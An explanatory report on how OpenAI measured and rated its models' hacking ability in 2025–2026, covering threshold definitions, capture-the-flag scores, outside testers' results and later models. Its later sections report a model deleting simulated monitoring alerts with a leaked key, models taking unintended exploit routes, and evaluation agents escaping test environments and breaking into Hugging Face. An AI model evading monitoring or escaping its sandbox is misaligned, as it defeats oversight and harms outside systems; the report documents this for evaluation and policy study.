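# OpenAI's 2025 statements on the rising cyber capability of its models

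## What OpenAI said between August and December 2025

OpenAI tests its leading AI models for the ability to break into computer systems and publishes the results when it releases each model. In a blog post on 10 December 2025, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it warned that this ability was growing fast. It cited scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of hacking test, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected its next models to continue this trend, so it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High, the lower of two capability thresholds in its safety policy.

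### The tests and the thresholds

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a program or machine they have prepared, and the solver has to break in and retrieve it. A beginner's puzzle might consist of only the line "iodj{khoor_uhdghu}", which becomes "flag{hello_reader}" when each letter is moved back three places in the alphabet. OpenAI uses much harder public challenges, which cover web applications, the analysis of programs, attacks on running software, cryptography and miscellaneous problems. The company grades them as high-school, college or professional level. At the upper two levels, it keeps only challenges that require chaining at least two steps of an attack and whose answers can't be copied from a textbook, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

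When OpenAI releases a model, it reports the model's safety tests in a document called a system card. Those tests follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company measures dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards a model needs. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The concern in each is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

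Each area has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, High means that the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two ways a model could do this. It could carry out whole attacks by itself, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened" targets, or it could automate the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The worry is that a model could do the skilled labour that limits how many attacks criminals and governments can run, which would allow more attacks even if the model invented nothing new.

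Critical is a much higher level. A model reaches it if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical, real-world systems. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched; an exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it.) A model also reaches Critical if it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI was still using this definition in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That same month, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

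Before OpenAI releases a model rated High in cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also needs tighter security around the model and, if staff will use the model on a large scale, protection against the model itself misbehaving. For a model rated Critical, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

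The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs test results along with everything else it knows and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Test scores alone therefore don't determine a model's rating. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI commits to starting work on the safeguards without waiting for the formal decision. The December phrase "as though each new model could reach" High seems to reflect this existing commitment more than a new alarm.

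### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2-Codex

In the card of 7 August, OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5 reasoning model performed about as well as its predecessor, o3, on CTF challenges and on the cyber range, an emulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step intrusion from start to finish. Without hints, GPT-5 solved none of the five range scenarios. A smaller version of the model solved one of the easier scenarios twice in 30 attempts. OpenAI concluded that the whole GPT-5 series fell short of High in cybersecurity.

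On 18 November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, as the most cyber-capable model the company had deployed. It still did not reach the High level, but OpenAI now expected models "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". This prediction was more definite than anything in the December post, which came three weeks later.

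The November card also explains what stood between a strong test result and a High rating. OpenAI had gone back over past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that every one of them took three skills:

- discovering advanced exploits that matter in practice
- automating an attack from beginning to end in pursuit of a goal
- working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery

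It paired these skills with three tests: the professional-level CTF challenges, the cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real, previously disclosed vulnerabilities in web applications. Excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because even the range had no defenders to detect and remove an intruder. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not excel on all three. Its CTF performance, the 76% cited in the later post, fell below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of possible High capability, and it made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench. OpenAI argued that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes rules out the scaled operation that defines High.

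The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach the High threshold. It recommended harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards, and continued care to ensure that outside testers drew out the model's full capabilities. It also suggested that OpenAI explore whether cyber harm could be assessed in ways other than the two routes in the Preparedness Framework.

A day later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), said the company was "taking steps to prepare for High capability". It also said that GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max was the first OpenAI model trained to work beyond its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can hold at once, by compaction. When a long task fills the window, the model condenses its earlier work and continues in a fresh one. In internal tests, it had worked on a single task for more than 24 hours.

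OpenAI issued its warning on 10 December and then made two releases in quick succession. The first, GPT-5.2, came out the next day. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the model's cyber ability at around the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and stated that no model in the GPT-5.2 family had a "plausible chance" of being High in cybersecurity. This fits awkwardly with OpenAI's promise, made a day earlier, to plan as though each new model could reach High. The two statements are compatible if the promise governs how OpenAI prepares for a model and the card records what it found after testing the finished one. "Plausible chance" is also a stock phrase from the framework, where it helps decide which releases need testing at all. Still, denying any "plausible chance" is strong wording for a model roughly level with one that had prompted a public warning.

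On 18 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, the programming version of GPT-5.2, and returned to its November wording. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), this was the most cyber-capable model the company had deployed and its strongest yet on the professional CTF challenges. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership decided that it lacked the consistency required for a High rating. The company again expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future.

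OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), reports that CTF scores rose sharply with GPT-5-Codex, again with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a third time with GPT-5.2-Codex. The increase from 27% to 76% given in the December post was therefore not a single jump. All three models belong to the Codex line, which OpenAI builds for programming, whereas the 27% is the score of the general-purpose GPT-5.

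### Two definitions of High

In the December post, OpenAI wrote that High models can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or can "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations" that have real-world effects. This differs in wording from the definition in the framework.

The December wording is stricter than the framework in some respects. Under the framework, a model could qualify as High by automating the exploitation of any vulnerabilities that matter in practice, including known but unpatched ones. The first half of the December wording requires a remote zero-day exploit, and it changes the target from "reasonably hardened" to "well-defended". The Critical definition also involves zero-days against hardened systems, so the main remaining difference is that Critical requires them across many critical systems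 and without human intervention.

The second half of the December wording is looser than the framework because of the word "assist". Both routes in the framework require automation, meaning that the model does the work. A model that meaningfully helped a skilled team of human intruders would satisfy the December wording, as long as the operation was complex and stealthy. The December wording also leaves out scale. The framework definition is about removing bottlenecks, and a single zero-day exploit against one well-defended company need not remove any.

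A model could therefore fit either definition of High better than the other. If a model could run crude attacks on thousands of moderately protected small businesses, using old vulnerabilities and no human labour, the case for rating it High would be strong under the framework and weak under the December wording. The reverse would be true of a model that served as a capable adviser to one elite hacking team.

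OpenAI seems to have considered the framework definition and the December wording compatible. In the GPT-5.2 card of 11 December, it gave the framework definition, then wrote "Concretely, this means" and added the December wording, as if the second explained the first. A week later, the card for GPT-5.2-Codex used the framework definition alone. The new wording may partly reflect the Safety Advisory Group's suggestion in November that the company look beyond its two routes to harm, but OpenAI did not say so. The choice of wording made little difference in 2025, because OpenAI judged both December models by the three skills and concluded that they fell short, but it would matter more for a model close to the threshold.

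### How firm the warning was

News reports made the December post sound more like a forecast than it was. Axios, which had the story first, opened by reporting that upcoming models were "likely" to pose a high risk, and used the same word in its headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. Reuters' full story, *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), said the models "could" pose a high risk, while a one-sentence Reuters item under the same headline said they "are likely to". Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI* for Bloomberg, stayed closest to the source, reporting that the company was "assuming" that new models can pose a high risk.

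The post doesn't include the word "likely." In it, OpenAI committed itself only to a trend it expected to continue and a planning assumption, and a company can sensibly plan for something it considers less likely than not. But Axios didn't misrepresent what OpenAI believed, because the November card had already shown that the company expected High models soon.

The reports also treated a level of capability as a level of risk. In the framework, High describes what a model can do, and how dangerous that is depends on the safeguards around it. OpenAI is partly to blame for the confusion, because it sometimes writes "High risk" in its own cards when it means High capability. Axios also described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly, but the framework makes both development and release depend on adequate safeguards and doesn't outright forbid releasing a Critical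 model.

OpenAI gave no date in the post and named no future model, and the phrase "near future" in the system cards is hardly more precise. As Axios pointed out, OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025. The next month, it rated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in that area. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product met the definition, so a High rating in cybersecurity could also come before proof of High capability.

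In an interview with Axios, Fouad Matin of OpenAI named the models' ability to work for extended periods as the "forcing function" behind the warning. In the November card, OpenAI had also listed better performance on long tasks among the main causes of the higher scores. It compared the model's search for vulnerabilities to brute force, with the model running many commands and trying many tools to see what works. Matin also said that attacks of this kind are easier to defend against: "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily."

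Together, the two remarks narrow the warning considerably. Persistence helps in a CTF challenge, where nobody is watching and a failed attempt has no consequences, but against a company with a working security team, every failed attempt is another chance to be noticed. Both definitions of High concern targets with defences, and the December wording explicitly includes stealth. On Matin's account, then, much of the rise from 27% to 76% came from an ability that would be less useful against such targets.

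## How the capture-the-flag scores were produced, and what outside testers found

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, time and software that testers use to draw out what the model can do. OpenAI changed both the model and the elicitation between GPT-5, which scored 27%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Codex-Max for short), which scored 76%. Its figures let us separate the two effects only roughly. GPT-5-Codex, a programming model released in September 2025, before the biggest known change in elicitation, scored 50%. So a little under half of the rise came before that change, and the rest came with it.

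### The challenges and the scoring

OpenAI rebuilt its CTF set in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It added more recent challenges and dropped those that were trivial or tested nothing useful, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. An in-house expert assigned each challenge by hand to one of the three levels. In July and August the set had over 100 challenges across all levels, but OpenAI's system cards don't include the number at the professional level.

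The 76% is a professional-level score, because that was the only level OpenAI reported in November. The 27% presumably is too, since OpenAI presents the two figures as one series. According to OpenAI, the older model o3 did better than GPT-5 on the professional challenges in August, so the 27% wasn't the company's best score even then.

If a third of 100 challenges were professional-level, the rise from 27% to 76% would mean solving about 25 challenges instead of 9, which is too large a difference to be luck. But each challenge would be worth about three percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models would mean little.

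The model works on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed, using software that lets it run commands much as a person would. It makes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each challenge. OpenAI uses these to calculate pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. OpenAI described this procedure the same way in August and November, so a new scoring rule doesn't explain the rise in scores.

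Memorisation might explain some of the rise in scores. Players often publish their solutions to public challenges, and a newer model may have seen more of them in training. In July OpenAI focused on results without web browsing, so that models couldn't look up answers, but a model could still recall answers it had learned in training. The cards don't estimate how large this effect is.

### What pass@12 means for a single attempt

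Suppose that all challenges are equally hard, that attempts are independent, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that all 12 attempts fail is (1 − p)¹², so

pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)¹²

On these assumptions, GPT-5's pass@12 of 27% corresponds to a success rate of about 2.6% per attempt, GPT-5-Codex's 50% to about 5.6%, and Codex-Max's 76% to about 11%. The success rate per attempt roughly doubled from each model to the next.

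This is a simplification, because real challenges vary in difficulty. At the opposite extreme, a model that solved 27% of the challenges every time and the rest never would also have a success rate of 27% per attempt. GPT-5's true average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 2.6% to 27%, and Codex-Max's could be anywhere from 11% to 76%. The published scores therefore don't establish how reliable either model was, and reliability was what OpenAI found lacking when it decided that Codex-Max fell short of High.

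OpenAI's description of the score, pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", is also ambiguous. The usual method averages over every possible choice of 12 attempts from the 16. A challenge that the model solved once in 16 attempts would then contribute 75%, the chance that a random choice of 12 includes the successful attempt. If OpenAI instead picks the best 12, the same challenge counts as fully solved, and the score is really pass@16. Which method OpenAI used hardly affects the comparison, because it used the same phrase for both models. But "best set" could also mean that OpenAI tried several settings and reported the most successful one, which would favor a model tested under more settings.

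### Compaction as a skill and as a test setting

The biggest known change in elicitation was compaction, which is especially useful in hacking tests because the model has to explore many paths and its commands can produce long logs that quickly fill its context window. To draw out the model's full ability, OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to 10 context windows in its tests.

Compaction is partly a trained ability, since a model has to learn what to keep from its earlier work. It also depends on the test setup, because the software around the model has to support it and the tester decides how many context windows to allow. The same model would probably score lower with only one window.

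It makes sense to count compaction as part of a model's capability when judging how dangerous the model is. OpenAI said at the launch that Codex, its programming product, compacts a session automatically when the window is nearly full, so an attacker using the model there would benefit too. It's less clear that the gain shows a growing skill at hacking, since GPT-5 never had the same room to work. OpenAI could have separated the effect of compaction from that of hacking skill by running Codex-Max with a single window, or by giving GPT-5 software that summarised its work, but it published neither result.

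GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training on programming, is the nearest substitute for that experiment. Two months before OpenAI released a model trained for compaction, its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) noted significant improvement by GPT-5-Codex on CTF challenges and the cyber range. So 23 of the 49 points probably didn't come from compaction, which leaves at most 26 that did. Some of those 26 may have other causes, because Codex-Max was also built on a newer underlying model. OpenAI also introduced a setting that lets Codex-Max reason for longer, and used it for the programming benchmarks in the launch announcement, but didn't specify whether the CTF runs used it.

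### CVE-Bench and the cyber range

The other two tests in the November card also showed large gains. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble porting the rest to its own systems. The model got only a general description of its task, without source code or details of the vulnerability, so it had to probe each web application from outside.

Codex-Max scored 80%, up from 53% for an earlier model, probably GPT-5-Codex. The earlier model was not the general-purpose GPT-5.1, which scored about 61% according to figures OpenAI published in December.

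The CVE-Bench score is pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. Scoring 80% this way is far harder than scoring 80% at pass@12 on the same tasks. OpenAI chose pass@1 to test consistency and because defenders can detect repeated attempts more easily. But its own experts considered the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, which makes failing one attempt in five look worse.

On the cyber range, Codex-Max passed six scenarios, partly passed one and failed one. The partial pass was in Leaked Token, where OpenAI found that the model had exploited a misconfiguration the designers hadn't intended. The model failed the most sophisticated scenario, in which it had to reach its target through another machine over an unstable connection and then gain higher privileges there.

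OpenAI had added four of these eight scenarios since August and gave no results on them for older models. On the other four, GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5.1 passed one, GPT-5-Codex passed two and Codex-Max passed all four. GPT-5-Codex did better than the newer GPT-5.1, which suggests that training on long programming tasks helped more than general model improvements did.

A model passes a scenario on the range if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts would have a 56% chance of passing. The results are therefore good evidence that Codex-Max could do things GPT-5 couldn't, but much weaker evidence that it could do them reliably.

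### Outside tests of Codex-Max

Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tested both models for OpenAI and found no such improvement. Its challenges involve attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading security monitoring. As in a CTF, the model has to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI published the comparison in the November card. It had published an earlier run of GPT-5, on a smaller set of challenges, in August.

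| Model and test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August set | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5, November set | 17 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 1 of 6 |
| Codex-Max, November set | 17 of 18 | 9 of 17 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular judged Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. A difference of three challenges out of 41 could easily be chance, so the result is poor evidence that the model had got worse. It is better evidence against a large improvement, because GPT-5 had left 11 of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and a gain as large as the one in OpenAI's CTF scores should have shown up there.

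The obvious explanation is that Irregular did not make full use of compaction. It had the software but too little time to experiment with it much. The length of the runs may also matter. In August, Irregular allowed GPT-5 50 turns per challenge, and a run that short might never fill a context window. OpenAI did not state a turn limit for the November test. It reported that Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, with automatic compaction switched on, when testing the next Codex model in December.

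But compaction may not explain everything. GPT-5-Codex had already made large gains on OpenAI's tests without being trained for compaction, so Codex-Max should have beaten GPT-5 on Irregular's challenges even with a single context window. Irregular may already have been getting better performance from GPT-5 than OpenAI was, which would have left less room for a newer model to improve.

Two other testers tried compaction and found that it made little difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max and 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, but the uncertainty ranges, 75 to 350 minutes and 65 to 270 minutes, largely overlap. METR had software for compaction, but in the time available it didn't find that Codex-Max did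 significantly better with it than with METR's usual set-up.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reran its longer tasks with compaction switched on. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings.

Neither result contradicts OpenAI's CTF scores. METR was studying whether models could automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control, and Apollo was studying scheming and sabotage. A model could improve sharply at hacking while its general time horizon grew by 20%, particularly if hacking tests reward long trial and error more than most tasks do. But the two results do make it less likely that compaction gives a large boost to every kind of long task. METR's work wasn't fully independent, since OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication.

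METR later checked whether its own software had limited GPT-5's performance. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR reported that GPT-5 did no better on its tasks in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's default set-up. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the samples.

### Whether the August score was too low

If OpenAI's tests understated what GPT-5 could do, part of the later rise in scores reflected ability the model already had. There were signs of this in August, when OpenAI found GPT-5 no better than o3 at CTF challenges, but Irregular found that it solved several that o3 had failed and did better on those both could solve. Irregular wrote that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but didn't follow it, either because it judged that the approach wouldn't work or because it pursued a simpler idea.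 Better prompts and software can sometimes correct that kind of failure.

OpenAI had noticed something similar when GPT-5's smaller version did better than the full model on the cyber range, which it thought was probably because the full model typically ran for less time. Some of GPT-5-Codex's gain may therefore have come from learning to keep working for longer. OpenAI also cautioned that its August results were probably lower bounds, since better software or elicitation could raise them substantially.

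A week after GPT-5's release, XBOW offered evidence that this was true. The company sells an AI system for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) replaced the system's mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini with GPT-5. They kept the rest of the system, which consists of hacking tools adapted for language models, agents that specialise in different kinds of vulnerability, and a coordinator that directs them.

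With GPT-5, the success rate of XBOW's agent on the company's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. XBOW then repeated a run against live targets from HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many in the same time. The median number of steps it needed to build a working exploit fell from 24 to 17.

XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that its platform unlocks hidden abilities. The doubling compares GPT-5 with competitors' models, not with o3 or with GPT-5 running alone. More tellingly, de Moor and Ziegler had got little benefit from o3 in the same system, although OpenAI's CTF test ranked o3 slightly above GPT-5. They credited GPT-5's success partly to its ability to write long, correct sequences of commands that explore a target and act on the results in one step. A bare test set-up might reward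 that skill less, though XBOW's targets were web applications, which are only one of OpenAI's five categories.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI, entered GPT-5 in three live competitions against people (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). The researchers pasted the challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt or gave them to Codex. In ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated competitions, GPT-5 finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, ahead of 93% of them. It beat about 90% of teams in each of the other two. The organisers wrote new challenges for these competitions and hadn't yet published them, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions.

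This ranking is compatible with a success rate of 27%, because a team can finish high in a difficult competition without solving most of the challenges. GPT-5 solved ten across all three events, and many of the other teams solved very little. GPT-5 also had some human help. When ChatGPT produced a wrong solution, the researchers showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake. For the three challenges they analysed in detail, Reworr and colleagues used GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power on each answer. It took 20 to 35 minutes on each challenge, with two requests. One was a cryptography challenge that 8% of teams solved, in a median time of almost six hours.

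## What the scores were taken to mean, and what later models showed

People interpreting the rise from 27% to 76% disagreed mainly about whether success at isolated hacking tasks predicts success at a whole operation against a defended target, and about what test result should make OpenAI treat a model as High. The models OpenAI released over the next nine months provide a lot of evidence on the first question and some on the second.

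### How people read the scores

OpenAI considered the gains real but thought CTF challenges alone couldn't show High capability. In the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI explained that CTFs test isolated technical skills along attack paths scripted by the designers. Someone running a real campaign also has to coordinate many steps, deceive people, disguise the activity and adapt when defenders respond. Of the other two tests, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and flaws in those are less widely useful to an attacker than flaws in an operating system. The cyber range has no defenders. It also has little of the clutter found in a network people actually use, which makes the best route to the target easier to find.

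The argument for acting before there is proof is that safeguards take time to build. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards it launched on 5 February 2026 took months of work, so that work must have started while every released model was still below High. If OpenAI had waited for a model that clearly crossed the threshold, it would have had to hold that model back for months or release it without adequate protection, and either would have been much worse than a false alarm.

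Allan Liska, a threat intelligence analyst at the security company Recorded Future, thought the danger was easy to exaggerate. In SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, he acknowledged that criminals and governments were making more use of AI, but said the resulting threats "do not exceed the ability of organizations following best security practices", though he allowed that this might change. His claim is about what attackers were doing at the time, so a CTF score can't refute it. If an organisation patches its software promptly, limits what each account can do and watches its network, many intrusions will fail whether a person or a model carries them out.

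Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security company ThreatAware, also recommended getting basic protections right, but was more worried. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that AI makes old kinds of attack more dangerous by adding scale and precision, and that models able to write zero-day exploits had "dramatically lowered" the barrier to entry for criminals. OpenAI hadn't yet claimed that any of its models could write such exploits.

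Neither Liska nor Abbott analysed the CTF data. Their advice would be sensible whether the latest score was 27% or 76%, so it isn't evidence of what the increase meant.

Other readers thought OpenAI was too slow to act on its own results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the card for Codex-Max in November and saw only two defensible responses to its scores on OpenAI's three tests. Either such results should trigger the next level of concern, or OpenAI needed harder tests. (Mowshowitz counted the partial pass on Leaked Token, one of the range scenarios, as a full one, on the grounds that breaking in by a route the designers hadn't intended is no less worrying.)

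The argument for this view is that a threshold restrains a company only if some result would trigger it. If a model can excel at every test and the company can still rate it below High, no test result would require a High rating. OpenAI had a partial answer. It judged that Codex-Max hadn't excelled on all three tests, and its Safety Advisory Group had already asked for harder ones. But Mowshowitz objected mainly to the rule that excelling would be "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, and OpenAI kept that rule.

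Mowshowitz also found it bizarre that Irregular had seen no improvement over GPT-5 and that OpenAI seemed so incurious about why. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, asked why the company couldn't wait a few more days to let Irregular try compaction. It's hard to see why not, since the delay would have been short and the experiment might have explained the biggest conflict in the evidence. Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI compromise by publishing the card at release with the results it had and revising it once the rest came in.

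### GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex

The next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, weakened the case for using CTF scores as a predictor. It set a record on the professional CTF challenges in December but passed only 8 of 11 range scenarios (72.7%), while Codex-Max had passed 9 (81.8%). A difference of one scenario doesn't mean much by itself. Still, GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that Codex-Max had passed, and it solved the one it gained, Leaked Token, by an unintended route.

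GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on CTFs but did better on the cyber range, which OpenAI had enlarged to 15 scenarios. It passed 12 (80%), compared with 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex and 9 (60%) for Codex-Max.

Two of its successes suggest why the CTF score didn't reflect the improvement. In one new scenario, the model had to realise that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out its weakness and take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them key technical details. The other success was in the unstable-connection scenario that Codex-Max had failed in November. The attack there is simple in principle but takes a lot of patient trial and error. In a CTF challenge, the model is given its target, so the challenge can't test whether the model would have noticed the target itself.

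Eight weeks after the December warning, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three tests.

In December 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex too error-prone on CVE-Bench to count as potentially High. That model scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. The range result is much stronger evidence of a real difference between the two models, but they did not differ meaningfully on the CTF test.

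In practice, OpenAI had moved close to what Mowshowitz wanted. It hadn't changed its rule, but it treated the first model that excelled on all three tests as High. That decision is consistent with the rule if strong test results can't prove High capability but can make it impossible to rule out.

OpenAI also took unintended solutions more seriously than before. In a scenario with simulated monitoring, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, found a key that the designers had left in a log by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts and retrieve the flag. The model failed once OpenAI fixed the mistake, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a fail. But it described the earlier behaviour as "realistic but unintended tradecraft", which is more or less Mowshowitz's point that real networks are full of such mistakes.

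Irregular's results gave much less support to the High label. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations in which a model has to plan, choose between branches, respect constraints and recover when something goes wrong. On Irregular's shorter challenges, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. It averaged 100% against 86% on simulated network attacks and 80% against 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and both models averaged 53% on evading detection. OpenAI had said in December that GPT-5.2 Thinking's model family had no plausible chance of being High. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and GPT-5.2 Thinking in Irregular's own, but the tests still gave little reason to single out GPT-5.3-Codex.

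### Longer operations and defended targets

A month later, the results on long operations changed abruptly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 5 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, although it passed one fewer range scenario than GPT-5.3-Codex. The table lists the models in order of release, with average CyScenarioBench success rates in brackets.

| Model | OpenAI's range | CyScenarioBench | Irregular's evasion challenges | Treated as |
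|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-Max | 9 of 15 | – | 43% | below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 0 | 49% | below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 0 | 53% | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 of 15 | 5 of 11 (11%) | 48% | High |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 of 15 | 7 of 11 (26%) | 54% | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 6 of 10 (27%) | 51% | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 9 of 10 (59%) | 52% | Critical |

CTF scores were a poor guide to how performance on longer operations changed from one model to the next. They rose when the range result fell, and stayed flat when it jumped. They were a better guide over the whole period, as the rise from 27% to 76% was soon followed by models that could manage much longer operations. A high CTF score seems to show that a model has the component skills, while its ability to combine them can arrive months later.

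The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap within a single model, GPT-5.5. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the model scored near the maximum on isolated tasks such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications. Of the six tasks that would take an expert around eight hours or more, it solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted its usual limit on how much text the model could process. But it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

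Simple arithmetic helps explain this. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model completes each with probability q, it completes the whole attack with probability q³². A 30% success rate then requires about 96% reliability per step, while 90% reliability would give a success rate of only 3%. Real attempts are more forgiving because the model can often retry a failed step. Even so, small gains in reliability can greatly improve the chance of completing a long operation, and a CTF score that requires only one success in 12 attempts is badly suited to detecting them.

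AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI cautioned that its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

The best evidence on that point is probably Irregular's evasion challenges, where the success rate has stayed at around 50% since December 2025. Over the same period, the success rate on Irregular's other two categories of short challenge rose from about 80% to 100%. Irregular changed some of its challenges and software during that time, so differences of a few points mean little, but an improvement in evasion as large as the one in the other categories would be easy to see.

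Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.5 reflects this split. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular thought the model might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which is one of the framework's two routes to High. But Irregular still saw limits in real-world use, because the model was weak in areas such as operational security (avoiding detection). Liska's position has held up best on these real-world limits.

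There is less evidence from real intrusions. SC Media noted that in November 2025 Anthropic had reported that suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers used its Claude Code service to automate an espionage campaign against 30 organisations. The case shows that attackers were already using a commercial model against real targets, but it doesn't show whether good security practice would have kept them out.

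In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking benchmark made up of isolated exploitation tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. The break-in makes it harder to treat good performance on such tasks as harmless, whatever its value as a predictor.

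### From High to Critical

By April 2026, the CTF challenges could measure little further improvement. GPT-5.5 reached the ceiling on the professional set and passed all but one of the range scenarios, yet OpenAI placed it below Critical. The deciding factor was a new test in which the model spent days looking for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software. It found credible leads but never built a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the model searched broadly enough but lacked judgement about which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into a usable attack.

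For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI built a harder CTF set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, but it failed to build a complete exploit against real software, so OpenAI kept it at High. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reported little advance in the most serious findings, since GPT-5.5 had found the most severe vulnerabilities in the evaluation too.

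These were the harder tests that Mowshowitz and the Safety Advisory Group had asked for. OpenAI had relied on proxy tests for High and treated the model as High when it passed them all, but for Critical it tried to observe the dangerous ability directly.

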